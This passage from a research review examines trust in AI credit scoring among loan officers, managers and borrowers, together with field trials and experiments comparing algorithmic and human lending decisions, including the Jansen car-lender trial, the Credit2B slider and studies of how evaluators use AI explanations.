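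The choice of respondents limits what the survey can show about trust. It covered routine users, which leaves out people who tried the AI and gave it up. Some respondents may also intend to keep using it only because their employer requires it, as the German bank did with CleverLoan. Fraud work also differs from lending. An employee might welcome an alert about a suspicious document but resent a score that rejects a familiar customer.

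Kaur (2025), in *Behavioural Determinants of Credit Appraisal*, surveyed 275 executives at public, private and foreign banks in India. The study uses questionnaires, fictitious loan applications and interviews to examine how officers form a judgement. None of its research questions or hypotheses concerns AI. For one part, Kaur selected 150 loan officers from the 275 and measured their attitude to risk with 22 statements, each rated from one to five. Officers who were more willing to take risks did not differ significantly in the information they gathered about borrowers. Experience had a strong effect on lending behaviour, and senior officers showed a stronger bias towards refusing loans.

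Kaur points out that approving a bad loan costs a bank far more than refusing a good one, but there are more good loans. If ten applicants for a loan like the electrician's each have a 10% risk of default, an officer who refuses them all avoids, on average, one loss of 5,000 and gives up nine gains of 800, or 7,200 in total.

This bias would complicate any survey about trust in AI. A cautious senior officer who overrules a system's approvals may distrust the applicants rather than the system. Kaur notes that few studies in India follow a case from the model's output to the employee's decision. Such studies could help researchers distinguish between these two reasons for overruling the system.

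Dodor and Ahmed (2026) surveyed loan officers at American banks about trust as it relates to small firms' accounting information and access to credit. This differs from trust in a program that reads a borrower's accounts.

### Credit professionals and brokers

Trade surveys cover AI, but they mostly reach people in related jobs. The Global Institute of Credit Professionals, a professional body owned by the training company Fitch Learning, ran one such survey. According to TechInformed's *Credit firms with more AI governance report higher impact*, it found that organisations use AI more for drafting, analysis and research, which are easier to check, than for credit decisions.

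The same survey found that 67% of organisations with eight or nine governance practices, such as clear accountability and checks on models, reported a high impact from AI, compared with 23% of those with one or none. Respondents rated the impact themselves, and organisations that already benefit from AI may have more reason to invest in governance. Some groups were also tiny. For example, 66% of those using AI in half to three-quarters of their workflows reported a high impact, but that was four of six respondents.

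Equifax's *Harnessing AI for Efficiency, Risk, and Fraud Protection* reports a survey that the credit bureau ran with AICM, a professional body for credit managers in Australia. In the survey, 77% of credit professionals felt more positive about AI's impact on their teams and industry than they had two years earlier. Equifax sells credit data and scores, so it benefits from such enthusiasm. The question also measures only how opinions changed, so someone who went from hostile to doubtful would count as more positive but might still not trust AI with a loan.

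A survey of more than 250 American mortgage brokers by the lender A&D Mortgage has a similar problem. Brokers help borrowers find a loan, but the lender decides whether to grant it. National Mortgage Professional's *Mortgage Brokers Adopt AI At Scale, But Execution Gap Emerges* reports that 55% of the brokers use AI daily or regularly, for work such as processing documents and communicating with borrowers. A&D Mortgage's *Technology in mortgage 2026* (2026) reports that 83% said they were fully comfortable adopting new technology. Neither figure shows whether brokers think AI should decide who gets a loan.

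### Senior managers

In September 2025, the research firm Phronesis Partners surveyed 209 senior decision-makers in credit, fraud and analytics at British and American lenders. The survey was for Experian, a credit bureau that also sells decision software to lenders. Experian's *What lenders think, and why it matters* (2025) reports that 84% call AI a high or critical priority for their strategy. The margin of error would be about five percentage points if the 209 were a random sample, but Experian does not say how Phronesis Partners found them, and managers interested in AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

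Respondents named operational efficiency (78%) and more accurate credit decisions (77%) among the top outcomes they expected from their AI investments. But 38% of lenders said they struggled to see a return on the AI they already had. The main obstacles were difficulty integrating AI with other systems, uncertain returns, high cost and a lack of expertise. Staff resistance was not among them, although bank employees in Tehran described plenty of it. Senior managers may not see such resistance, or the survey may not have offered it as an answer. None of the published answers concerns human review.

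Lenders give AI high priority, but most do not yet use it widely. In Experian's *Connected Intelligence* (2026), published nine months later, 68% of financial institutions were still at an early or emerging stage of adoption, and fewer than 30% had extended AI into core risk work at scale. Both results help Experian sell software, because they show lenders that their competitors want AI but have mostly made little progress with it.

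Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from American lenders, surveyed them in 2018. It found that 26% were using AI or machine learning and that the share could reach 60% within two years, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *More Than 25 Percent of Lenders Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

Five years later, Fannie Mae (2023) repeated the survey among senior mortgage executives and found adoption much the same. National Mortgage News' *Mortgage lenders take one step forward, two back in AI use* reports that limited or trial use had risen from 13% to 22%, but the shares of lenders that had fully rolled out the technology or planned to had fallen. If the 26% in 2018 included trials, about 13% of lenders had gone further than a trial. That share then fell, so total use in 2023 would be below 35%, three years after it could have reached 60%.

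The 2023 figures are too old to show how many lenders use AI now. They also provide little information about credit decisions, because Fannie Mae asked about applications that included property valuation and virtual assistants as well as default risk. But they show how far expected use can exceed actual use.

### Borrowers

The best evidence on borrowers comes from the *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) by Consumer Reports, a non-profit organisation that tests products and campaigns for consumer protection. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, questioned 4,073 American adults for the survey between 12 September and 16 October 2025. NORC recruits its panel from randomly selected households. The margin of error is two percentage points, but the results depend heavily on the question asked.

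| What Consumer Reports asked about | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI that approves or denies mortgage applications | at least somewhat comfortable | 20% |
| AI that sets your loan interest rate | at least somewhat comfortable | 33% |
| Companies using AI to help decide on credit applications | trust them at least somewhat to do so responsibly | 39% |
| Companies using AI to make credit decisions | trust them at least somewhat to do so responsibly | 35% |
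| A right to opt out of AI decisions on major financial matters | yes | 77% |
| What should happen after an AI error, such as denying you a loan | a human should review the decision | 48% |

Trust is only about four points higher when AI helps to decide than when it makes the decision. This small gap is surprising if borrowers greatly value having a person involved. Perhaps many respondents did not notice the difference in wording, or doubted that the person would change much.

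The 48% who wanted human review after an error are hard to compare with the 77% who wanted a right to opt out, because the opt-out was a yes-or-no question, whereas respondents chose human review from a list on which they could tick several items. People often tick only the items that matter most to them, so the other 52% did not necessarily oppose a review. The question also applies only when the borrower knows there was an error. An applicant like the man with the severance payment usually knows only about the refusal, and needs the review to find out whether something went wrong.

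Respondents who had experienced an automated credit decision were less negative than the mortgage answers suggest. Of these respondents, 37% felt generally positive about the experience, 34% felt negative and the rest had no opinion. They were 16% of the sample, about 650 people, so the three-point difference could easily be due to chance. Consumer Reports does not separate borrowers who got their loan from those who were refused, and getting the money within minutes is an obvious reason to be pleased. Its summary says that most people who knowingly encountered AI in financial services reported negative experiences, but its figures do not show a negative majority for any type of encounter.

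In a Consumer Reports survey, most people said that if a lender refused them a loan, they would want a full list of the factors and their weights, whether or not AI had made the decision. This was the most popular choice of explanation, picked by 63% for a decision made by AI and 61% for one made by people without AI.

Consultancy surveys have similar findings but are less informative. For its *Consumer Lending Radar Survey 2026* (2026), PwC surveyed 4,100 Americans between 2 February and 15 March 2026. All had recently taken out a mortgage, home equity or car loan, or planned to. Three out of four wanted a human involved in "loan approvals and closings". PwC advises lenders on technology and customer service. The result combines approval with closing, when the borrower signs the final papers, so it may include people who want help with the contract but would not mind a computer approving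 the loan.

### What "a human involved" can mean

Borrowers who say in a survey that they want human involvement in credit decisions probably mean a full review by someone who can reverse a refusal. But the term can also mean just a signature, so a bank could cite the same answers to defend having staff only sign off on decisions.

Consumer Reports came closer to this distinction in a question about AI agents that would handle the customer's own money. Among respondents, 47% said they would be more comfortable if they could speak to a human at any time to override or stop the agent, but only 32% chose knowing that another person had reviewed the decision before it became final. These agents would work for the customer, not the lender, so the comparison with loan decisions is loose. Still, the answers suggest that some people care more about being able to reach someone who can intervene than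 about a check they never see.

Survey questions about human review also rarely include its price. In the Consumer Reports survey, only 18% of respondents put faster decisions among their top priorities for financial services, so many borrowers might accept a wait. But 44% named lower costs, and a lender has to recover the wages of the officer who does the review. It would be more useful to ask borrowers whether they would pay, say, 30 more for an employee to read their documents before any refusal.

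### Stated trust and observed use

What loan staff tell researchers about their trust in AI may not match how they handle loan files. Dodor and Ahmed draw on psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, in which attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if people have control over it. Loan officers may lack access to AI they would like to use, or have to use AI they would rather ignore. For the same reason, a chief risk officer's statement that AI is a critical priority does not show whether branch staff believe the score.

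How often officers agree with a system does not measure their trust in it either. Suppose two officers each decide 200 applications before seeing the AI's recommendations, and may then change their decisions.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the officer and the AI agree at first | 160 | 100 |
| Cases in which they disagree | 40 | 100 |
| Disagreements in which the officer switches to the AI's answer | 10 | 70 |
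| Final decisions that match the AI | 170 (85%) | 170 (85%) |
| Share of disagreements settled the AI's way | 25% | 70% |

Officer A and Officer B could both truthfully report in a survey that they follow the AI 85% of the time, even though Officer A usually keeps to the original decision when the AI disagrees and Officer B usually switches to the AI's.

To tell them apart, a bank has to record the officer's own view, the AI's view and the final decision. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered trial scheduled to run from September 2025 to the end of September 2026, was designed to record all three. The researchers planned to give an AI assistant to loan officers with odd staff numbers, and to compare approval rates and the performance of approved loans. These records measure the AI's influence cleanly only if officers record their own view before they see the AI's assessment, since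 an officer who has already seen it may adopt it without noticing.

Even Officer B's 70% rate of giving way to the AI does not show whether the trust was deserved. Officer B gave way too rarely if the AI was right in 90 of the 100 disagreements, and far too often if it was right in only 40. The distinction affects profit. *The Value of Man in AI Man* reports that in small-business lending, officers add less profit where algorithm aversion is stronger.

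## Field trials comparing machine decisions with human discretion

To judge whether a loan officer defers to an AI too often, a bank needs to know which of them assesses applicants better. The default rates on the loans each approved are hard to compare because lenders rarely give people and software the same applicants.

### Why raw default rates mislead

Suppose a bank's software approves 1,000 people with an average default risk of 5%, while officers receive another 1,000 from the referral band, with an average risk of 15%. The officers correctly pick out the safer half of their group, whose average risk is 8%, and approve only them. The default rate will be 5% for the software's approvals and 8% for the officers', even if the software would have done worse with the officers' applicants. In a 2025 study of American car loans, Khoei writes that lenders typically use automated and human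 assessment for different kinds of borrower, which creates the same obstacle to comparing the two.

Researchers can adjust for differences in income or credit score only if the lender recorded them. Random assignment also accounts for unrecorded differences. If the lender assigns each application to one of two groups at random, the groups will be alike on average, and any later difference beyond chance comes from how the lender handled them.

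Even a randomised trial can show only which process produces better loans, not how many good applicants each process turned away.

### A car lender that assigned applications by chance

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) studied a large American car lender that launched an automated system in 2013 but kept its underwriters, the staff who assess applications and set loan terms. The lender gave each application an equal chance of going to the system or an underwriter. In conference slides, Jansen and colleagues (2021) reported a total of about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states, leading to about 140,000 loans.

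Borrowers apply through the car dealer, who sends the application to several lenders and chooses among their bids. This lender made loans on only about 7% of applications, because it refused some and lost others to rival bids. According to an early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), the borrowers were subprime, meaning they had poor credit records, and the average loan was slightly more than $17,800. Neither the borrowers nor the dealers knew about the experiment.

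Jansen and colleagues explain in their online appendix that underwriters used guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The system instead put the borrower's details into a simple equation whose weights came from a regression, so the trial does not show what a current model could do.

| | Underwriters | System | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the sum invested | 26.4% | 29.1% | 2.7 points (10.2%) |
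| Loans that defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% | 1.6 points (6.8%) |
| Average interest rate | about 18.7% | about 19.1% | 0.44 points |

The study's two main results, 10.2% higher profit and 6.8% fewer defaults, are relative figures. With the system, there were 16 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans, a drop of 1.6 percentage points.

Many loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate the remaining payments. The result does not seem to depend on these estimates. Among the roughly 18,900 loans whose full original term had passed, the system's profit was 2.5 points higher and its default rate 1.7 points lower.

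Part of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. On a loan of $17,800, an extra 0.44 percentage points costs the borrower up to $78 in the first year. A lender would count this as better pricing, but it doesn't benefit the applicant.

### Why the gap was wider on complex loans

According to the abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters and the system performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the system's stayed relatively stable.

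Jansen and colleagues measure complexity by the likely error in a default forecast, which they estimate from more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans. Complexity is different from risk. If 95% of borrowers of a certain type default, lending to them is very risky, but the outcome is easy to predict. In the slides, they separate the two and find that the profit gap grew with complexity but did not clearly depend on the likelihood of default.

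Their explanation is that people can weigh only so many facts at once. When a borrower has a good credit score, a steady income and few debts, every fact suggests low risk, and an underwriter will reach much the same answer as an equation. A borrower with a low score, a past bankruptcy, a rising income and a nearly new car is harder to assess because the underwriter has to decide how much each fact counts against the others.

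The guidelines may also explain part of the gap. Everyone in a tier gets the same rate, although some are riskier than others, and finer tiers might have narrowed the gap without replacing the underwriters. Inconsistency between underwriters seems to have mattered less. Their interest rates differed more than the system's from what the loan's characteristics would predict, but only by about 6% of a standard deviation.

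Performance on the easier loans was similar but not equal. The appendix divides borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio, and the system earned more in all nine resulting groups.

| System's extra profit, in percentage points | High debt-to-income | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

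These results cast some doubt on the idea that people add most in a referral band. But the underwriters started from the guidelines, rather than from a score and new evidence, and never met the borrower. Dealers sometimes gave them extra information that helped the borrower get credit, but dealers had an interest in selling the car. The German couple with the severance payment were a different kind of hard case, because one letter could settle the question.

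### Risky loans just under a threshold

The lender restricted high-risk borrowers' loans that exceeded 125% of the car's value, which is $12,500 for a car worth $10,000. Above this threshold, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate, which made the bid less likely to win. An underwriter who wanted to win therefore had a reason to favour risky borrowers whose loans fell just below the threshold.

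Underwriters had a stake in winning contracts. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines* at a conference, reports that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. For example, an underwriter might win seven loans from 100 bids, each worth $4,700 to the lender. If lower rates would win eight loans worth $4,000 each, offering them would earn the underwriter another $41 but lose the lender $900. The quarterly payment reduces this conflict but may not remove it.

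The loan data fit this account. Human-underwritten loans clustered just below the 125% threshold, and the borrowers in that cluster had lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies than the pattern in nearby loans would suggest. The system's profit advantage was 2.3 percentage points on nearby loans and 7.5 points just below the threshold. After three years, the gap in default rates was about one percentage point on nearby loans, which could be chance, but it was eight points wider just below the threshold.

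At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, loan officers changed the data until an application passed. Jansen and colleagues looked for similar manipulation at a car lender, where inflating a car's value could bring a loan under 125% of that value, and found no sign of it. The underwriters there seem to have bent the rule by choosing which loans to bid for and at what price, so checking documents would not have stopped them.

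Indarte suggests that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If so, the underwriters' poor results on these loans might reflect their pay more than the limits of their attention, and the lender could improve results by keeping the staff and changing their bonus. Indarte proposes checking whether loan-to-value ratios cluster more strongly below 125% among complex loans. Incentives at that threshold cannot explain the whole profit gap between the system and the underwriters, however, because only about one loan in eight had a ratio between 122.5% and 127.5%, and the system was also more profitable outside that range.

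Indarte would also have liked data on rejected applicants, to confirm that the system and the underwriters received similar cases. According to the early draft, the lender sent a larger share of loans to the system near the end, as managers gained confidence in it. Jansen and colleagues compare loans from the same month, which accounts for the changing share as long as loans were still assigned at random within each month.

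The trial data end before the pandemic, but Khoei found that automated assessment of car loans did worse than human assessment during it. The study compared similar borrowers just above and just below credit scores at which some lenders sharply change how often they automate decisions. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial, but it supports the view that people can react to a sudden change before a model has data on it.

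### A slider for trade creditors

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested a smaller change. The lenders were trade creditors, companies that deliver goods and let the customer pay later. They subscribed to Credit2B, which uses a neural network to predict whether a business will pay on time. It gives each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line, the most the customer should owe at once.

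Costello and colleagues randomly chose half of 428 lenders to receive a slider on 30 November 2018. The slider started at the recommended credit line, and the lender could move it up or down. The other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment, which covered nearly 500,000 borrowers.

Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendation to some extent. Before the trial, the amount a customer owed differed from the recommended line by an average of 51%. But many lenders needed the Credit2B report to get a loan approved internally, and some had to follow it strictly. The slider changed the figure in the report, so a credit manager could act on private knowledge and still have a report that matched the decision.

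To measure the effect, Costello and colleagues compared how much each group changed:

effect = (change among lenders with the slider) − (change among lenders without it).

This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as slow payment after Christmas. The slider widened the average gap between the loan and the recommended line by 18 percentage points. For a recommended line of $100,000, the typical gap would be about $69,000 instead of $51,000. Increases were much larger than cuts, but total lending did not measurably change, so lenders appear to have offset a few large increases with many small cuts. They moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

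These customers nevertheless paid better than the scores implied. Costello and colleagues report that lenders with the slider saw a 13% larger reduction in late payment and sent fewer loans to debt collectors. Late payment here means a sum due one month was up to 30 days overdue the next, which is much less serious than default.

The slider may well have increased sales, but the trial gives little idea by how much. The reported 68% larger increase in orders for lenders with the slider is based on a coefficient of 0.679 from a regression on the logarithm of orders. The exact conversion is e^0.679 − 1, or 97%, which would mean orders nearly doubled relative to the other group. The margin of error runs from about 4% to 270%. It is also unclear how orders could double while the credit that finances them stayed the same.

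### Where discretion helped, and where it hurt

The improvement in payment came almost entirely from private companies with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, which made up only about 11% of the loan records for private companies. Lenders with the slider did no better than those without it on listed companies or on private companies with social media accounts. Discretion therefore helped with customers who had the least information online, as the theory of soft information predicts.

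Payment got worse among customers with many suppliers. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders knowingly accepted more risk with these customers to win orders away from competitors. A model trained only to predict late payment would not weigh that risk against the extra orders. But the data on orders cover each lender as a whole, so they do not show whether the customers who paid late were the ones who bought more.

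The researchers tracked payment for only two months after the lenders made their adjustments. Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the researchers had to infer the slider's use from the amounts customers owed. They did not register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare, although a later computer search for the groups with the largest adjustments picked out similar ones. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

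### Did lenders use private knowledge?

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether the slider worked by releasing soft information. If it did, lenders should have made their biggest changes for customers they had known for years. But the extra deviations were 23 percentage points for newer clients and 9 for long-standing ones. They also appeared larger for listed companies than for private ones, although listed companies publish their accounts.

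Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers closely, just when the model has few transactions to learn from. That is plausible, and the comparison with listed companies rests on too few loans to mean much. They also found that lenders had commented on 18% of borrowers with large deviations, but only 6% of those with small ones. Some of these comments contained genuine soft information, such as a rumour that a business had lost its largest customer.

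One of Sutherland's alternative explanations is that the slider drew attention to the credit line. Lenders who received it also got an email, a webinar and a homepage banner encouraging them to consider whether each line was right. They may have looked harder at information they already had, or chased late payers more actively. A third group that received the reminders but no slider would have helped to separate the effect of the reminders from that of the slider.

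Sutherland also notes that a supplier offering trade credit profits from the sale as well as from repayment, so it may give a new customer generous credit just to win the account. This could explain the larger changes for newer clients, but not why payment improved.

### How both trials can be right

The car lender replaced the underwriter with software, while Credit2B let people adjust the software's recommendations. Someone who makes worse credit decisions than a model overall can still have information that would improve the model's recommendations.

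In an invented example, four groups of 100 people apply for a loan like the electrician's, which earns 800 or loses 5,000. The software reads the written record correctly. The officer knows the applicants but reads records poorly, so relies only on personal knowledge.

| Written record | Officer's knowledge | Default risk | Profit from lending to all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | favourable | 4% | 56,800 |
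| good | unfavourable | 10% | 22,000 |
| poor | favourable | 13% | 4,600 |
| poor | unfavourable | 35% | −123,000 |

The bank earns 78,800 if it uses the software, which approves everyone with a good record, and 61,400 if it relies on the officer, who approves everyone who makes a favourable impression. It earns the most, 83,400, if it combines the two and refuses only applicants whom both would reject.

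The gain over the software alone is small and depends on the officer adjusting the software's answer only where the extra knowledge justifies it. An officer who rejected applicants with good records would lose 22,000 of profit from the second group. The slider trial found both a gain and a loss, with better payment from little-known firms and worse payment where suppliers competed.

Neither trial studied bank officers deciding on ordinary bank loans. The car lender's underwriters had no contact with borrowers and bid against rival lenders, while the trade creditors dealt with their customers regularly and had goods to sell them. An officer considering the electrician's van loan can ring her and read her contracts, but does not supply her with cable every month. Indarte asks whether algorithms would do worse in small-business lending, where soft information matters more. In the slider trial,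 people made the lending decisions with or without the slider, so there was no fully automated group.

### Newer trials

Recent field experiments come closer to bank lending but do not fill this gap. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to compare advice from AI alone with advice from AI and a human adviser together. The advice was about investments, so there were no loan defaults to measure. The experiment described in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) concerns loans, but it tests how evaluators should handle disagreement with an algorithm.

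The closest match is *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, the registered trial of an AI assistant for loan officers. The researchers planned to train general-purpose AI models on the bank's own lending history, so the assistant would be far more modern than the car lender's equation. Loans from the trial's last month, September 2026, have had little time to default. The plan also doesn't include a group of applications that the AI decides alone, so the trial can test whether the assistant helps loan officers, but not whether the bank would do better without them.

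## Experiments on how loan officers use AI advice

AI advice improves lending only if loan officers follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators decided on each loan application alone, then again after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Their second decisions were better than both their first decisions and the algorithm's own, for approvals as well as refusals.

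The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Lu told ASU News that the gain came from evaluators correcting mistakes in a fairly small number of cases, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. To see how both can be true, suppose three officers each review 1,000 applications with an AI that is wrong about 100 of them.

| | Never overrules | Overrules selectively | Overrules often |
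|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 60 | 300 |
| AI mistakes corrected | 0 | 45 | 80 |
| Correct AI decisions overturned | 0 | 15 | 220 |
| Mistakes left at the end | 100 | 70 | 240 |

The third officer catches the most AI mistakes, but the bank would make fewer errors without that officer's review.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in cost. A loan like the electrician's either earns the bank 800 or loses it 5,000. Officers who turn refusals into approvals therefore have to be right more than six times in seven for the bank to come out ahead, but about one time in seven is enough when they turn approvals into refusals.

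Lu said that the evaluators wrongly rejected fewer good applicants without approving significantly more who would default. But even a statistically insignificant increase in defaults could cost a lender money. Suppose a bank earns 800 on each good loan and loses 5,000 on each default. If an officer approves 20 good applicants who would otherwise have been rejected, the bank earns an extra 16,000. Three additional defaults would reduce that gain to 1,000, and a fourth would turn it into a loss of 4,000. A difference of four defaults among several hundred loans would rarely be statistically significant.

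### Reasons that conflict with each other

Wang and colleagues divided the evaluations into four scenarios, in which evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant and either could or could not see the algorithm's main reasons. According to Lu, seeing the reasons barely raised the rate of disagreement but made overrides more selective.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to what they call the algorithm's "self-contradiction". Suppose a system recommends refusing the electrician and gives two main reasons, a five-month fall in income and steady payments from regular customers. The second points towards approval, so the officer has cause to examine this file more closely than the other fifty that day. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when its reasons conflicted, and these disagreements were more likely to improve the decision.

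Evaluators whose judgement simply differed from the algorithm's also disagreed with it more, but without improving the results. This weakens a common argument for hybrid arrangements, that people add value because they think differently from software. A different opinion helps only if the officer can tell when to act on it.

*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his own research, reports that showing evaluators the AI's reasons increased the value of working together when evaluators had rich information but reduced it when information was limited. A likely explanation is that an officer with a thin file has nothing to check the reasons against. If the system cites unstable income and the officer can see only last year's total, the officer can be persuaded without being able to tell whether the income was unstable.

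Lu and other colleagues have since tested prompts meant to change how evaluators approach the advice. In one microlending experiment, evaluators who were told that they were the main authority in the decision processed the information more deeply and felt more responsible, and their decisions were no worse. In another, prompts to consider the borrower's perspective and circumstances improved accuracy. Both studies are still under review at journals, but a bank could test such prompts on its own staff at little cost.

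### More information and explanations together

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a similar pattern in a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, whose platform operates in China according to *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025). They varied how much information evaluators received, whether evaluators worked with the machine and whether it explained its predictions.

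Evaluators did not improve on the machine when they had only a large amount of information or only explanations. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking, in which an explanation drew evaluators' attention to a fact and they connected it with other facts they had overlooked that could correct the machine's mistake.

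The two experiments support each other, but less than two unrelated studies would, because Lu and Zhang worked on both. They differ on when combining people and the algorithm helps. Wang and colleagues found that the two together did better than either alone, though the gain varied across the four scenarios. Lu and Zhang found no gain unless evaluators had both extensive information and explanations.

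The referral band sends people the cases closest to the cut-off, whereas Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and using people for cases whose facts do not form a clear pattern. An applicant with an average income, average debts and one late payment may be close to the cut-off without being puzzling, while the puzzling file of the couple living on severance pay may fall well outside the band. A bank could refer files in which important facts point in opposite directions, whatever the score, and compare the results with those from its ordinary band.

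Additional information can also become less useful when many applicants use a language model to write it. In another field experiment that Lu summarises, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applicants who used a language model. When 15–30% used one, more qualified borrowers got loans and the default rate did not change. At 60–75%, the applications read so alike that evaluators put in less effort and became more cautious, and the loans they approved performed worse. An officer who relies on how an applicant explains a gap in income may therefore learn less from a written explanation than from a phone call.

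### Loan specialists who gave the AI too little weight

In both of these experiments, some evaluators improved on the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, studied a case where evaluators could not, because the AI had all the information they saw. The researchers recruited 149 American loan specialists (loan officers, underwriters and processors) with an average of 12 years' experience. Participants decided on simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit. The researchers knew the outcomes of these applications and paid participants ten cents for each correct answer.

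Each specialist made ten decisions under each of five conditions. In one, they saw only the application. In another, they also saw the AI's estimate of the borrower's chance of repaying on time. In the other three, they learned only whether the AI's score was above or below a threshold.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and exact AI score | 70% |
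| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |
| *For comparison: approving everyone* | 66% |
| *For comparison: following the AI every time* | 82% |

The two-point gain from showing the exact score could be due to chance. A plain yes or no at the right threshold helped more, although it contains less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong explain that people who give their own impression too much weight will reject some applicants to whom the AI gives a 55% chance of repaying. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50, the specialist can't tell those applicants from others with a 90% chance, and approves them all. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the yes or no than with the exact score.

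Even with the best signal, the specialists made mistakes in 26% of cases, compared with 18% for the AI. Keeping a person in the decision when that person had nothing to add therefore raised the error rate by 8 percentage points.

The result does not apply to an officer who has new evidence. In the override calculation for the electrician, maintenance contracts justified lending at a scored risk of 15% but not at 30%. The officer cannot tell these cases apart if the screen shows only "no". The threshold would also need to change. Dreyfuss and Hoong rewarded correct approvals and correct refusals equally, which makes 50% the right threshold, but the bank in the electrician's example needs a repayment chance of at least 86.2%.

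The specialists differed widely in how they used the AI. Men and women did about equally well without it, but men gained nearly four times as much from it as women did. Less experienced specialists did worse alone and improved more with the AI. When offered a choice, 69 of the 149 wanted the exact score, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the best threshold for each person would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points, but they have not tested this.

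### Managers who kept their opinions

Bank managers may also ignore advice about their own bank's loans. *Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) describes a study in which Carter and Hersh (2020) worked with a large bank to predict how loans would perform. Most managers who saw the algorithm's insights did not change their beliefs.

This could be algorithm aversion, but managers may also have good reasons for it. A manager who already puts a borrower's risk at 15% has no reason to change that estimate if the algorithm gives the same figure, and another may have information about the borrower that the algorithm lacks.

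Harding and Vasconcelos's research suggests that much of managers' judgement rests on recorded facts. They examined 37,449 ratings of business borrowers at a large American bank between 2010 and 2018. Managers could adjust the rating from the bank's scorecard, and more often moved it towards higher risk than lower. Software trained on the bank's data reproduced the managers' final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, relying mainly on financial figures and less on assessments of the borrower's management. A manager who rejects an algorithm's advice may therefore be applying a consistent rule that another algorithm could learn. Harding and Vasconcelos did not test whether the adjustments predicted default, so the rule could be wrong.

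A score can also affect how hard people work. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, ran a randomised trial at a Colombian bank that was introducing credit scores. When scores were available, credit committees put more effort into applications that were hard to assess, and their output on these cases rose. Lu and colleagues found the opposite among buyers in a Chinese company's procurement department, who made less effort when AI advised them directly. The buyers worked harder when only their managers saw the advice. Procurement differs from lending, but a bank could test the same arrangement by showing the AI's assessment only to the managers who review loan officers' assessments.

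### Why tests on the public say little about loan officers

Researchers often test AI advice on members of the public because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants saw 11 facts about each applicant and decided alone, then received the AI's prediction and could change their answer. Some could explore explanations on a dashboard, and others through a chat interface.

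Users of both interfaces relied on the AI too much, following it even when it was wrong. A chat assistant powered by a language model increased this overreliance. He et al. suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding the system. If the same happens in banks, the plain-language explanations that finance professionals ask for could make staff less critical of the AI.

One reason He and colleagues chose the loan task was that laypeople are familiar with loans, but that is different from having assessed hundreds of them. Laypeople have little knowledge they can use to question the AI's advice, while loan officers may be too confident in their own knowledge. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment gave good advice too little weight rather than too much, and those with the least experience gained most from it. This suggests that testing people with no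 experience will overstate how readily loan officers follow AI advice.

A participant who approves a bad applicant in an online test loses a few pence at most, while a loan officer may have to explain the loan to a manager a year later. Officers also use the same system for months and remember its mistakes. Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment has some of these weaknesses too, since its specialists made hypothetical decisions for small bonuses and could not contact anyone.

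Experiments on the public are better evidence about loan applicants than about loan officers. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), an experiment by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, consumers who received more information about how a lending algorithm worked felt more confident in judging its decisions but on average judged them worse. This matters for the new right to a review in the EU, because applicants have to recognise a faulty decision before they can contest it, and a longer explanation will not necessarily help them see that the bank has misread their income.

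### Whether reviewers reduce discrimination

EU law relies on human oversight partly to protect people from discriminatory software. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether oversight provides this protection in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, half from banking and half from human resources.

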